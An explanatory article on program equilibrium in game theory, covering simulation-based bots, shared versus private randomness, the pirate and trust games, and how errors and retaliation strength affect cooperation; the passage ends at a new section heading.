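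All this demands a lot from the players. They need a system that tracks which parts of its memory a simulated program reads, and opponents whose programs take random numbers as input instead of generating their own. They also have to agree that private randomness is an offence. Filan doubts they would, since a player might reasonably think private random numbers are nobody else's business.

Oesterheld grants the point and gives examples on both sides. Private randomness is suspicious when a thief picks one of 20 resources at random and the only defence is to catch the theft at that resource. Choosing a password is a legitimate use, since everyone else could work out a password chosen with the shared numbers. In the current scheme, the protection would come from punishing anyone who used the password to steal. He thinks policies could tolerate private randomness in games where it does no harm.

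The shared numbers could come from a central party, but Cooper and colleagues also sketch a way for the players to produce them. Each player includes a random string of k bits in their program. The programs combine the strings so that each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of strings have a 1 in that position. They then use the result to seed a pseudorandom number generator. If even one player picks a string at random, independently of the others, the combined string is random, so the other players can't bias it through their choice of strings.

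However, k bits allow only a finite number of sequences, so there must be a last possible time step. A program on that step can't be in a simulation and could defect safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that identifying the step would take too much computation when k is large, and note that the possible gain shrinks towards zero as k grows. They leave the details to future work.

### A signal that stops all the programs together

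DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, had already used shared randomness to make simulations stop together. Their players have private information. In their example, country 1 offers to split a disputed territory with country 2, without knowing how strong country 2's army is. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which country 1 could attack. Country 2 needs a way to disclose the information only to an opponent that has committed not to misuse it.

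DiGiovanni and Clifton build such a commitment by extending the ε-grounded FairBot. Cooperation now means disclosing one's private information and playing the agreed action, and each program simulates the others to check that they do both. To make the simulations end, all the programs share a signal that has access to the call stack (the computer's list of unfinished function calls) and draws one random number for each level of nesting. A call can read the numbers for its own level and the next, but it can't tell which level it is on, so it doesn't know whether it is in a simulation. The simulations are certain to end once the numbers fall below ε on two levels in a row. At ε = 0.1, that takes 110 levels on average.

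In Cooper and colleagues' design, the programs coordinate when to stop by removing numbers from the shared sequence, so no signal has to inspect the call stack. Cooper and colleagues also point out that DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs can read an opponent's exact probabilities, so they need to look at each opponent only once. Correlated π-bots observe only one sampled action per player and time step, but they can follow any repeated-game policy, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs either play the agreed action or punish.

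The equilibrium is also only approximate. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a player can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game by deviating. This bound is 23% of that payoff at ε = 0.1 and 2% at ε = 0.01.

A further difficulty is that a program's source code may reveal its owner's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything another agent had refused to disclose.

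### Recursive joint simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use a separate device, instead of the programs, to run the simulations. The device simulates the whole encounter between the agents and shows them the result before they act. Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs as, very roughly, a decentralized version of this device.

A single simulation would not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have watched one know that they are in the real game, so they defect whatever it showed. The simulated agents therefore also get a device that runs a simulation, as do the agents in that simulation, and so on. At each level, the device runs no simulation with some probability, say 1%, which ends the nesting. The agents at the deepest level act first, without having seen a simulation. The agents at each level above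 see what all the deeper agents did before they act, so the real agents see the complete record. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

An agent who has watched 40 nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or part of a larger stack. Kovarik and colleagues' result implies that, with a refusal rate of 1%, the chance that it is real is 1%, however many simulations it has watched. The agent gains from defecting only if it is real. Otherwise, the agents above it see the defection and can punish it. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to a repeated game for any number of players, which gives them the same kind of folk theorem.

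The theorem also covers unfair outcomes. One agent could defect whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10, and threaten to defect permanently unless the other cooperates even then. With a refusal rate of 1%, the first agent would defect about 10.5% of the time. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, it would average 3.10 and the other 2.69. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only if each gains by it, because each has to choose to delegate the decision to an agent that the device can simulate. This should rule out results worse than ordinary play, but 2.69 is much better than the 1 from mutual defection, so the exploited player would have reason to take part.

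A fixed limit on the number of simulations causes the same problem as a finite random seed. An agent who has watched the maximum number of simulations knows that it is real, not simulated, and defects. The agents one level down then have nothing to gain by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies to every level below. This eliminates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although some other games have cooperative equilibria even with a known last round.

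The device also has to produce simulations that the agents can't distinguish from reality. Kovarik and colleagues are confident that this is possible in simple settings. In their example, Alice and Bob each authorize a trusted third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each gives her a program that takes a list of donation amounts from the nested simulations and returns a donation. If her computer is secure, neither program can tell which run will move real money. If the programs had to make the payments through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. The players might be able to do without Cecile by using cryptography to run the simulation jointly, in a way that reveals nothing to anyone if one of them departs from the procedure.

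## What is lost when each program has only private randomness?

The folk theorem for correlated π-bots requires every program to receive the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues also study the case where each program receives only its own random sequence. Their uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bot works almost exactly like the correlated one, except that it runs the other programs' code on its own random numbers because it has no access to theirs.

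These programs still halt with probability 1, and memoization still keeps their expected running time finite. If they all agree to cooperate on every time step, they always cooperate. But they no longer reconstruct the same history. Suppose ε is 0.1, program 1's sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, and program 2's begins 0.07. Program 1 is then on time step 4 and reconstructs three earlier rounds, while program 2 is on time step 1 and acts without simulating the others.

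### Punishers who act alone

Oesterheld explains the difficulty to Filan with an example in which two players want to deter a third, Alice, from defecting. Alice's program uses its private random numbers to decide whether to defect. The other two programs each simulate hers, but with different random numbers from the ones it uses in the actual game. Whether a player catches Alice is therefore independent of whether she defects and of whether the other player catches her. For example, Player 1's program might simulate a history in which Alice defected and both others punished her, while Player 2's simulates one in which everyone cooperated. Player 1's program then defects and Player 2's cooperates, an outcome that matches neither history.

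Filan asks whether the punishers might also mistake each other for the culprit. Oesterheld thinks they would not, because in player 1's simulation, player 2's program runs on player 1's random numbers and so finds the same defection by Alice. The full history still shows who defected first, but the players can't be sure they will punish at the same time. This problem doesn't arise with the joint simulation device of Kovarik and colleagues, because it shows every agent the same record.

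A simple guessing game illustrates how much a team can lose when its members have only private randomness. Two teammates and an opponent each say heads or tails, and the team wins if all three match. The opponent knows the team's strategy but not its random numbers. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) shows that the team can guarantee a 1/2 chance of winning with a shared coin but only 1/4 with separate coins. With three teammates, the figures are 1/2 and 1/8. If each pair of the three teammates shares a random number that the third can't see, the best strategy raises the chance of winning from 1/8 to about 0.278, which recovers less than half of the loss.

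Teams without shared randomness do better when they can try repeatedly. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) describes two robots that must get past a scanner, which can watch only one of them at a time. The team fails if both cross at once. The paper shows that even with separate random numbers, the robots can make their chance of success as close to 1 as they like, for example by each crossing so rarely that they almost never cross at the same time. But players in a program game receive their payoffs only once, so their programs can't wait for a round in which the punishments happen to coincide.

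### The pirate game

Cooper and colleagues' main example is a game in which punishers have to act together. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each can cooperate, defect by running off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone lawyer can't stop a defector, but two lawyers can, and everyone then gets 9 after fees. If several pirates defect, only the first two in numerical order get away with any gold. Pirate 1's payoffs are:

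| Pirate 1 | The other two | Pirate 1's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Both cooperate, or one cooperates and one hires a lawyer | 10 |
| Defects | Both cooperate, or one cooperates and one hires a lawyer | 14 |
| Cooperates | At least one defects | 0 |
| Defects | At least one defects | 14 |
| Cooperates or defects | Both hire lawyers | 9 |

With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain full cooperation by hiring lawyers once anyone deviates. Both punishers find the same deviation, so both hire lawyers. Cooper and colleagues show that this works for any ε up to 1/5.

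Suppose each program has only private random numbers, and pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability q. The program bases its choice on the number just after the first one below ε, which is 0.50 in the sequence 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, 0.50. A program that simulates pirate 1 removes only numbers that come before the 0.04, so pirate 1's program reads 0.50 at every simulated time step. If q is 3/4, it defects at every step. With another sequence, it might cooperate at every step.

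So each punisher catches pirate 1 with probability at most q, however many time steps it simulates. If pirate 1's program instead made a fresh random choice on each time step and defected 10% of the time, each punisher would observe at least one defection with probability 91% at ε = 0.01. When the program makes the same choice on every step, that probability is 9.9%.

Suppose that pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4 and the others respond by hiring lawyers. Both hire lawyers with probability 9/16, which gives pirate 1 a payoff of 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, an average of 13. The overall average is

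$$\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot 9 + \tfrac{7}{16}\cdot 13 = 10\tfrac{3}{4}.$$

If the others punish by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 from each of its own defections. When it cooperates, it gets 10 if neither punisher has caught it and 0 otherwise. The average is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 14 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3\cdot 10 = 10\tfrac{21}{32}.$$

Either way, pirate 1 gets more than 10. Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two punishments is no better than using the more effective one alone, so full cooperation can't be an equilibrium of these programs. The calculation ignores the small chance that a punisher acts without simulating anyone, but that chance would only help pirate 1.

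Why 3/4? The same formulas give pirate 1's payoff for other values of q:

| Chance that pirate 1 defects | Others hire lawyers | Others defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.9 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Let q be the probability that pirate 1 defects. Lawyers deter pirate 1 when q is close to 1, because both punishers then catch it. Defecting in return deters it when q is lower, because the punishment usually comes when pirate 1 is cooperating and has 10 to lose. When q is between about 0.69 and 0.88, neither punishment works. The punishers can't base their choice of punishment on q, because a single simulated history shows only whether pirate 1 defected in it.

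### Which payoffs survive

Cooper and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general condition. Suppose the agreed strategies are $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and give player i a payoff of $v_i$. Player i deviates with probability q, and then uses another strategy $s'_i$. Each other player j has a punishment rule $S'_j$, which specifies a response to each action that i might take when deviating. Write $S'_j \bullet s'_i$ for j's average response to $s'_i$. An equilibrium of uncorrelated π-bots requires, for every player i,

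$$v_i \ \ge\ \min_{S'}\ \max_{q,\, s'_i}\ u_i\Big((1-q)\,s_i + q\,s'_i,\ \ \big((1-q)\,s_j + q\,(S'_j \bullet s'_i)\big)_{j \ne i}\Big).$$

The other players need a single set of punishment rules that makes every deviation unprofitable, whatever its probability q, even though each of them punishes only with probability q and independently of the others. The pirates can't meet this requirement. The order of the minimum and maximum matters because the punishers fix their rules before player i chooses q.

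The condition is also almost sufficient. Cooper and colleagues prove that uncorrelated π-bots with a small enough ε can sustain the agreement if every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff by at least some fixed positive multiple of q.

The condition is simpler for small q, because two players almost never depart from the agreement at the same time, so only separate departures matter. For some choice of punishments, player i's gain from deviating alone, plus the change in i's payoff from each punisher acting alone while i keeps to the agreement, must total zero or less. In the pirate game, pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting alone. A lone lawyer doesn't change pirate 1's payoff, so the total with lawyers is 4 and pirate 1 benefits from small deviations. A lone defector lowers pirate 1's payoff by 10, so the total with defection is 4 − 10 − 10 = −16 and pirate 1 doesn't benefit from small deviations.

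### Games where coordination doesn't matter

Independent punishments work as well as joint ones in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. In these games, a player's average payoff depends only on how often each player takes each action, not on which actions coincide. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is one example, which is why the ε-grounded FairBot could deter defection even when its punishments did not coincide with the defections.

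Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem for these games. Uncorrelated π-bots can sustain any payoffs the players could produce by choosing independently, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff.

The three-player blame game, in which player 1 must punish whichever of the other two defected first, is separable. Suppose player 2 defects with probability q. It gains 5 each time. Player 1 catches it with probability at least (1 − ε)q and takes 3 from it. Player 3 catches it independently, with at least the same probability, and costs it another 3 by defecting. Player 2's net gain is therefore at most

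$$5q - 6(1-\varepsilon)\,q,$$

which is negative whenever ε is below 1/6. Sometimes only one of the others catches player 2, but their punishments still add up to the same average loss. The limit on ε is also the same as with shared randomness.

### Two simulations in the trust game

Even in two-player games, uncorrelated π-bots can enforce some agreements that Oesterheld's original π-bot can't. In Cooper and colleagues' example, player 1 has $3 to keep or send. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 returns either $4 or $2 and keeps the rest. The players can agree that player 2 returns $4 on odd time steps and $2 on even ones. Player 1 sends the money unless the latest simulated round is an odd one in which player 2 returned only $2. At ε = 0.1, player 1 averages $3.05 and player 2 averages $2.95, while a player 2 who always returned $2 would average about $2.11. The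 original π-bot can't enforce this agreement because it observes one action without its time step, so it can't distinguish a scheduled $2 return from cheating.

A harsher version, in which a greedy player 2 keeps all $6, defeats the uncorrelated π-bots:

| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 sends** | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

The players want to sustain an outcome in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 is fair. Player 2 gains 4 from being greedy when player 1 sends, but loses only 2 when player 1 keeps the money as punishment and player 2 is fair. The gain exceeds the loss, so player 2 benefits from being greedy with a small probability.

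To see this directly, suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if player 2 is fair in the simulation. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, its average payoff is

$$(1-q)\big(2(1-q) + 6q\big) = 2 + 2q - 4q^2.$$

Player 2's expected payoff is highest at q = 1/4, at 2.25 instead of 2. Player 2 gains from being greedy some of the time because its greed often goes unpunished. At q = 1/4, the simulated player 2 is fair three times in four, and player 2 then has an independent 1/4 chance of being greedy in the actual game.

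Cooper and colleagues' solution is to simulate player 2 twice, on independent random numbers, and send the money only if both simulations are fair. Player 1's program can get the two sets of numbers by splitting its own sequence into odd and even entries. Cooper and colleagues state without a calculation that this is an equilibrium. A new calculation confirms it. Player 2's average payoff becomes

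$$(1-q)^2\,(2+4q) = 2 - 6q^2 + 4q^3.$$

The last two terms equal −2q²(3 − 2q), which is negative whenever 0 < q ≤ 1, so player 2 never gains by being greedy. Player 1 has no reason to deviate either, since sending to a fair player 2 gives 4 and keeping gives 3.

Two simulations are only just enough to deter greed. If player 2 is greedy with probability q = 0.01, it loses 0.0006. With a third simulation, its payoff becomes (1 − q)³(2 + 4q), and the same probability of greed lowers it by about 0.02.

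Multiple simulations are safe here because player 2's agreed program outputs "fair" without simulating anyone. It is always on time step 1, so no regress can start. Oesterheld told Filan that a program could run 10,000 simulations of its opponent in such one-sided cases. When both players have something to enforce, each program needs to observe the other. Each can still take several independent samples of the other's behaviour, but only from time steps earlier than its own.

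### Why better simulations can't rescue the pirates

The trust game suggests that a cleverer design might also work for the pirates. To test this, Cooper and colleagues define a much broader class of programs, called simulationist programs. A simulationist program may use the other players' programs only by running them. It can run them on any random numbers, but the opponents it gives them in the simulation must be programs from the actual game or other simulationist programs. Uncorrelated π-bots are simulationist, and so is DefectBot, because it never refers to the other programs.

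Without the restriction on simulated opponents, a program could learn about another program's text by running it. Suppose SpaceBot cooperates only if its opponent's code contains a double space. A program could run FairBot against SpaceBot. FairBot would usually simulate SpaceBot and copy its action, which would reveal whether FairBot's code contained a double space. This would bring back the sensitivity to spacing that simulation is meant to avoid.

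Cooper and colleagues also exclude programs that punish by running forever. The programs must still halt if one player replaces theirs with any program that halts on the same inputs.

Under these conditions, every simulationist program has a time step, even if nobody designed it with one. The time step is one more than the number of levels of simulation the program starts, given its random numbers. If a program's simulations go five levels deep, the programs it simulates can go at most four levels deep, so it can observe the others only at earlier time steps than its own.

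A player can exploit this by deviating only on late time steps. The player submits a program that runs the agreed program and counts how deep its simulations go. It does what the agreed program would do before some time step t, and plays something else from t onwards. Another program can observe this deviation only if that program is on step t + 1 or later. With a later t, the player deviates less often, but the others can also catch the deviation less often.

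Cooper and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of simulationist programs can leave a player with a profitable deviation of this kind. This holds even if the players observe one another's exact probabilities on every earlier step, so taking more samples doesn't remove the restriction.

For the pirates, the argument goes as follows. Choose the latest time step t such that pirate 1 is on step t or later at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects on those steps. Let p be the probability that it does so. If the others punish by defecting, pirate 1 gets at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5, so they have to hire lawyers. Suppose, to make deterrence as easy as possible, that pirate 3 always hires one. Pirate 2 does so with probability d. Pirate 1 then gets 9 with probability d and an average of 10 + 4p otherwise, so deterrence requires

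$$4p\,(1-d) - d \le 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d \ge \frac{4p}{4p+1}.$$

When p is at least 3/4, so is the right-hand side. Pirate 2 must therefore be on step t + 1 or later at least 3/4 of the time to catch pirate 1 often enough. Pirate 2 could then defect on those steps, so by the same reasoning, pirate 1 must be on step t + 2 or later at least 3/4 of the time. This contradicts the choice of t as the latest such step.

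Moving t later doesn't help, because each pirate would always have to go one step deeper than the other at least 3/4 of the time. Programs that halt can't do this, because their chance of reaching step t falls to zero as t grows.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that simulationist programs can't attain Tennenholtz's full folk theorem without shared randomness. Programs that compare texts can sustain 10 for each pirate without random numbers. If one pirate submits a different program, the other two find the same mismatch and both hire lawyers. The players could also create shared random numbers from random strings in their programs, but a program that reads a string in another program's text is no longer simulationist.

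### What remains open

The theorem rules out some payoffs but doesn't show that simulationist programs can reach the rest. A full answer is difficult partly because programs may need unusual distributions of time steps. The π-bots all use a geometric distribution, in which each further step is less likely by a constant factor. Cooper and colleagues construct a game between a government and 99 citizens in which a geometric distribution isn't enough.

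The government chooses democracy or dictatorship, and each citizen pays or evades taxes. The desired outcome is democracy with everyone paying. A citizen gains 1 by evading under democracy, but under dictatorship loses 10 by evading and only 0.1 by paying. To deter citizens who evade only on very late steps, the government must reach late steps more often than they do. The government gains 1 from dictatorship and loses 100 only if all 99 citizens evade at once. A democratic government loses 10 if only some of them evade.

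With geometric distributions, a government deep enough to catch late evasion could become a dictatorship at least 93% of the time, while each of the 99 citizens would notice with probability below 93%. The chance that all of them noticed would be less than 0.1%, too small to deter the government.

A different pair of distributions passes the theorem's test. The government is on time step 1 with probability 80%, and each citizen is on time step 2 with probability 99%, with the rest spread thinly over later steps. A government that always chose dictatorship would face a revolt by all the citizens. If it chose dictatorship only on later steps, some citizens might notice and evade, usually while the government was still a democracy and had 10 to lose. The citizens can't profit from evasion either. But passing the test doesn't prove that any programs sustain the outcome.

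For two-player games, Cooper and colleagues identify a large class of outcomes that the theorem doesn't exclude. Each player must get strictly more than their minimax payoff. For any other pair of strategies, at least one player must be worse off if both players switch to it, and at least one must be worse off when the effects of each player switching alone are added up. Mutual cooperation in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma meets these requirements, and so does sending with fairness in the harsher trust game. Simulationist programs can sustain both outcomes, but it is unknown whether they can sustain every outcome in the class.

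Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might sustain more equilibria. Each player would have their own distribution of time steps, and each program would take several independent samples of the others' behaviour on early steps but only one on later steps. It would also check whether a simulated program was following its agreed policy, so that it didn't punish a program for punishing someone else. They conjecture which equilibria such programs could sustain but have no proof, and they don't know how far these fall short of the limit set by their theorem.

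## How often will a program punish by mistake?

In the harsher trust game, player 1 can simulate player 2 twice or 10,000 times and punish after a single greedy result. This never punishes player 2 by mistake if it submits the agreed program, which is fair every time. But some agreements allow an occasional defection, and real programs sometimes output the wrong action. If a fault made player 2's program greedy 1% of the time, 10,000 simulations would almost certainly include a greedy result, so player 1 would almost always punish. This is mistaken retaliation, which means punishing an opponent that was keeping to the agreed behaviour.

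Oesterheld and Cooper et al. both assume that code runs without errors, and they don't calculate how often their programs would punish by mistake. The error rates, thresholds and payoffs below are new calculations for the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Counting defections

Suppose an opponent has promised to cooperate at least 95% of the time, and cooperates exactly 95% of the time. A program simulates it 20 times, each time with fresh random numbers, and punishes if it sees any defection. The chance of 20 cooperations in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so 64% of the time the program punishes an opponent that kept its promise.

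The program could tolerate a few defections, but then it would also miss some opponents that break the promise:

| Runs | Defections that trigger punishment | Chance of punishing a 95% cooperator | Chance of punishing an 80% cooperator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 or more | 64% | 99% |
| 20 | 2 or more | 26% | 93% |
| 20 | 3 or more | 8% | 79% |
| 20 | 4 or more | 1.6% | 59% |
| 100 | 11 or more | 1.1% | 99% |

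With 20 runs, every change to the threshold lowers one kind of error and raises the other. With 100 runs, both can be small, because the 95% cooperator averages 5 defections and rarely has more than 11, while the 80% cooperator averages 20 and rarely has fewer than 11.

Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. To keep both error rates near 1%, a program needs about 580 runs to distinguish an agent that cooperates 95% of the time from one that cooperates 90% of the time, and about 11,000 runs if the second agent cooperates 94% of the time.

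These runs take little compute if the opponent's program doesn't simulate anyone, but if it does, each run triggers more runs. Suppose two programs each take k independent samples of the other at every earlier time step, and the simulated copies do the same. A program on time step t then makes (k + 1)ᵗ⁻¹ − 1 runs. On time step 4, that is 9,260 runs if k = 20 and about a million if k = 100. The unproved design that Cooper and colleagues sketch would limit this growth by taking only one sample on later time steps.

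The paper's other programs can avoid the statistics by replacing a random strategy with a fixed list of actions. An opponent could agree to defect on every 20th time step and cooperate on the rest, which at ε = 0.01 means defecting 4.5% of the time. One simulation per time step then shows whether it kept to the list. This requires the opponent to use time steps too, because a program that draws a random number and defects 5% of the time would soon depart from the list.

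Little published work covers how to estimate a randomizing opponent's probabilities. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid the problem by assuming that programs can read each other's exact probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, make a similar assumption for a single player, who gives up some payoff to learn the opponent's probabilities. They leave simulation by repeated random samples to future work. The nearest study they cite, by Harris and colleagues, examines persuasion when one party can simulate the other multiple times to learn how it will respond.

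### How much punishment a deviation needs

A counting rule punishes every opponent above the threshold equally, however much each gained by defecting. An opponent that cooperates 80% of the time gains 0.2 on average from its defections and loses 3 each time it is punished. Punishing it 6.7% of the time would cancel the gain, but the rule of four in 20 punishes it 59% of the time. An opponent that always defects gains 1, so the program has to punish it at least a third of the time. A fixed penalty that deters constant defection is therefore far larger than the one needed to deter occasional defection.

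The threshold also lets the opponent defect occasionally with little risk of punishment. Against the rule of four in 20, a selfish opponent does best by defecting about 3% of the time, for an average payoff of 3.02.

A program that runs a single simulation has neither problem. Ignoring ε, it defects with probability ρq against an opponent that defects with probability q, so doubling q doubles both the opponent's gain and its punishment. The program doesn't need the value of q. Running 20 simulations and defecting with probability ρ times the share in which the opponent defects would give the same average punishment.

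At ρ = 0.4, this program retaliates against the 95% cooperator 2% of the time, while a program that uses 20 runs and tolerates no defections retaliates 64% of the time. Extra runs help in this game only if the agreement allows some defections without punishment, because the program then has to estimate how far the opponent exceeds that allowance.

### How one error spreads

Programs can also retaliate by mistake when both are supposed to cooperate every time. Suppose each output, in a simulation or in the actual game, flips to the other action with a small probability δ, perhaps because of a bug or a hardware fault.

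Take two ε-grounded bots that retaliate with probability ρ, and let d be the probability that one of them outputs Defect. A bot simulates its opponent with probability 1 − ε, observes a defection with probability d, and then retaliates with probability ρ. So it selects Defect with probability m = (1 − ε)ρd. The output is Defect if the bot selects Defect and no flip occurs, or if it selects Cooperate and a flip occurs:

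$$d = (1-\delta)\,m + \delta\,(1-m) = \delta + (1-2\delta)(1-\varepsilon)\rho\, d.$$

Solving for d gives

$$d = \frac{\delta}{1-(1-2\delta)(1-\varepsilon)\rho}.$$

When δ and ε are both 0.01 and ρ is 1, each bot defects 34% of the time, although only 1% of outputs flip. Each player's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.33. If ρ is 0.4 instead, each bot defects 1.6% of the time and the average payoff is 2.97.

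The difference comes from what happens to an error deep in the chain of simulations. With ρ = 1, every level above the error copies the defection until a second error reverses it, so the actual program defects whenever the chain contains an odd number of errors. At ε = 0.01, the chain has 100 levels on average and therefore one error on average. A smaller ε puts more levels between the opening cooperation and the actual output, which leaves more room for errors. With ρ = 0.4, a defection survives three more levels only about 6% of the time, so the length of the chain hardly matters:

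| ε (with δ = 0.01) | Defection rate at ρ = 1 | At ρ = 0.8 | At ρ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.001 | 48% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

As ε approaches 0, the defection rate at ρ = 1 approaches 50%, and the program might as well toss a coin.

Errors spread like this only if they occur inside the simulations. If only the final outputs could flip, for instance because of a fault in sending them, no simulation would contain an error, and each player would defect just 1% of the time.

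Repeated games have a similar problem. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes how, after an error, two tit-for-tat players can get stuck taking turns defecting. One remedy is generous tit for tat, the repeated-game counterpart of an ε-grounded bot with ρ below 1.

Policies that punish permanently do worse still. If two correlated π-bots follow grim trigger with δ = ε = 0.01, a bot finds at least one error in its simulated history 66% of the time and then defects, even if the bots save and reuse their simulations. The folk theorem for these bots relies on permanent punishment, so its equilibria are fragile if programs make errors.

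*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares the two approaches in games where players can revise their planned actions until a deadline. Its "limited retaliation" strategies retaliate with adjustable strength and can return to cooperation after an error. In simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas with error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, these strategies had a clear advantage over grim trigger. The paper suggests searching for the best retaliation strength at each error rate.

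### Choosing ρ

Without errors, ρ must be at least 1/(3(1 − ε)) to deter defection. Errors raise the minimum slightly, to

$$\rho \ge \frac{1}{3(1-2\delta)(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is about 0.34 at δ = ε = 0.01. So ρ = 0.4 still deters. Each extra defection gains the opponent 1 and costs it 1.16 on average.

When programs make errors, deterring defection is no longer enough for an equilibrium, because retaliating is itself a defection that the other program may punish. At ρ = 1, a player whose opponent submits FairBot gets 2.33 by submitting FairBot and 2.95 by submitting CooperateBot, which never retaliates, so two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium. But if both players switched to CooperateBot, either could exploit the other.

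The incentive to stop punishing shrinks as ρ falls. At ρ = 0.4, switching to CooperateBot gains only 0.001. At the minimum ρ, it gains nothing, because the opponent's payoff is the same however often the opponent defects. The two bots then form an equilibrium again, and each defects 1.5 times as often as outputs flip. But at this ρ, the opponent gains by defecting if the designer has even slightly overestimated how much punishment lowers the opponent's payoff.

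Lenient programs still do worse against DefectBot. At the same error rates, a program averages 0.42 against it with ρ = 0.4 and 1.00 with ρ = 1. If many copies of a program must all use one of these values, and they meet only each other or DefectBot, full retaliation gives them a higher average only when more than about 53% of their opponents are DefectBots.

A program could be lenient without randomizing. For example, a correlated π-bot could follow tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and so ignores isolated errors. But an opponent that defects on every other time step never defects twice in a row, so it goes unpunished and earns about 3.5 on average. With random leniency at ρ = 0.4, every defection brings the same expected punishment, whatever pattern it belongs to.

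Tournaments between repeated-game strategies also favour some forgiveness. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the two best-known tournaments around 1980, with no errors in play, and tit for tat won both. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Wu and Axelrod later tested three strategies against all 63 entries from the second tournament, with a 1% error rate. Generous tit for tat did well, as did contrite tit for tat, which accepts punishment for its own mistaken defections instead of retaliating. Win-stay, lose-shift did poorly.

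Simple forgiveness may not work best against a more varied set of opponents. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) ran 272 strategies, including the original entries, with error rates of 1% and 5%. Cooperation fell, but the best original entry came 5th at the 1% rate and 3rd at the 5% rate. The paper suggests that some of the original strategies were too complex for Axelrod's error-free tournament, but that their extra mechanisms help when errors occur.

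### Defecting 5% too often

An opponent might also deliberately cooperate only 95% of the time when the other player expected 100%. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld asks, "If I defect 5% more, how much should you punish me for that?" but has no general answer. He thinks a harmless deviation should not ruin the outcome, but which deviations are harmless probably depends on the game. He finds it unclear how much a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma should tolerate an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

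Nash equilibrium doesn't determine how harshly a program should retaliate. In the standard game, defecting an extra 5% of the time gains the opponent 0.05, so an extra 1.7% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. Without errors, any harsher response deters it too, and the opponent never deviates, so the extra harshness doesn't lower anyone's payoff. Harshness makes a difference only when someone does deviate, but the difference can be large. If two ε-grounded bots each defect outright 5% of the time and otherwise behave as before, then at ε = 0.01 they end up defecting 84% of the time if ρ is 1, but only 8% of the time if ρ is 0.4.

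Ignoring small deviations isn't safe either. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, an investor can learn exactly how often a borrower's robot will repay. The investor would still lend if the robot had a 1% chance of stealing the money, so the borrower has no reason to make it repay 100% of the time. The same argument applies to each further reduction, until the robot repays only about 83.5% of the time and the investor barely breaks even.

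The two players may also disagree about what the agreement was, or what it should have been. The online article *ultimatum game* discusses this problem for a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and rejects any lower offer. Then both get nothing when a proposer offers $4.99, even if the proposer sincerely considers that fair. But if the responder accepts less than $5, proposers will offer less.

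The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested an informal solution in which the responder rejects unfair offers just often enough to make them less profitable for the proposer than fair ones. A responder offered $4 accepts with slightly less than 5/6 probability, so the proposer, who would keep $6, expects slightly less than $5. An offer of $4.99 is accepted about 99.8% of the time, so a disagreement over one cent costs almost nothing. Setting ρ just above the minimum has the same effect for small defections. According to the article, nobody has derived a formal solution from first principles.

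*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* applies the idea to agents that know each other's source code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. One agent considers total payoffs of 12 each fair, while the other thinks it should get 13 and the first agent 11. They might settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each gets 1 less than if it had accepted the other's idea of fairness, so neither gains by pretending to have a more demanding one. Both still do better than the 8 each would get if both defected in every round.

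## What changes when inspecting the opponent is costly or incomplete?

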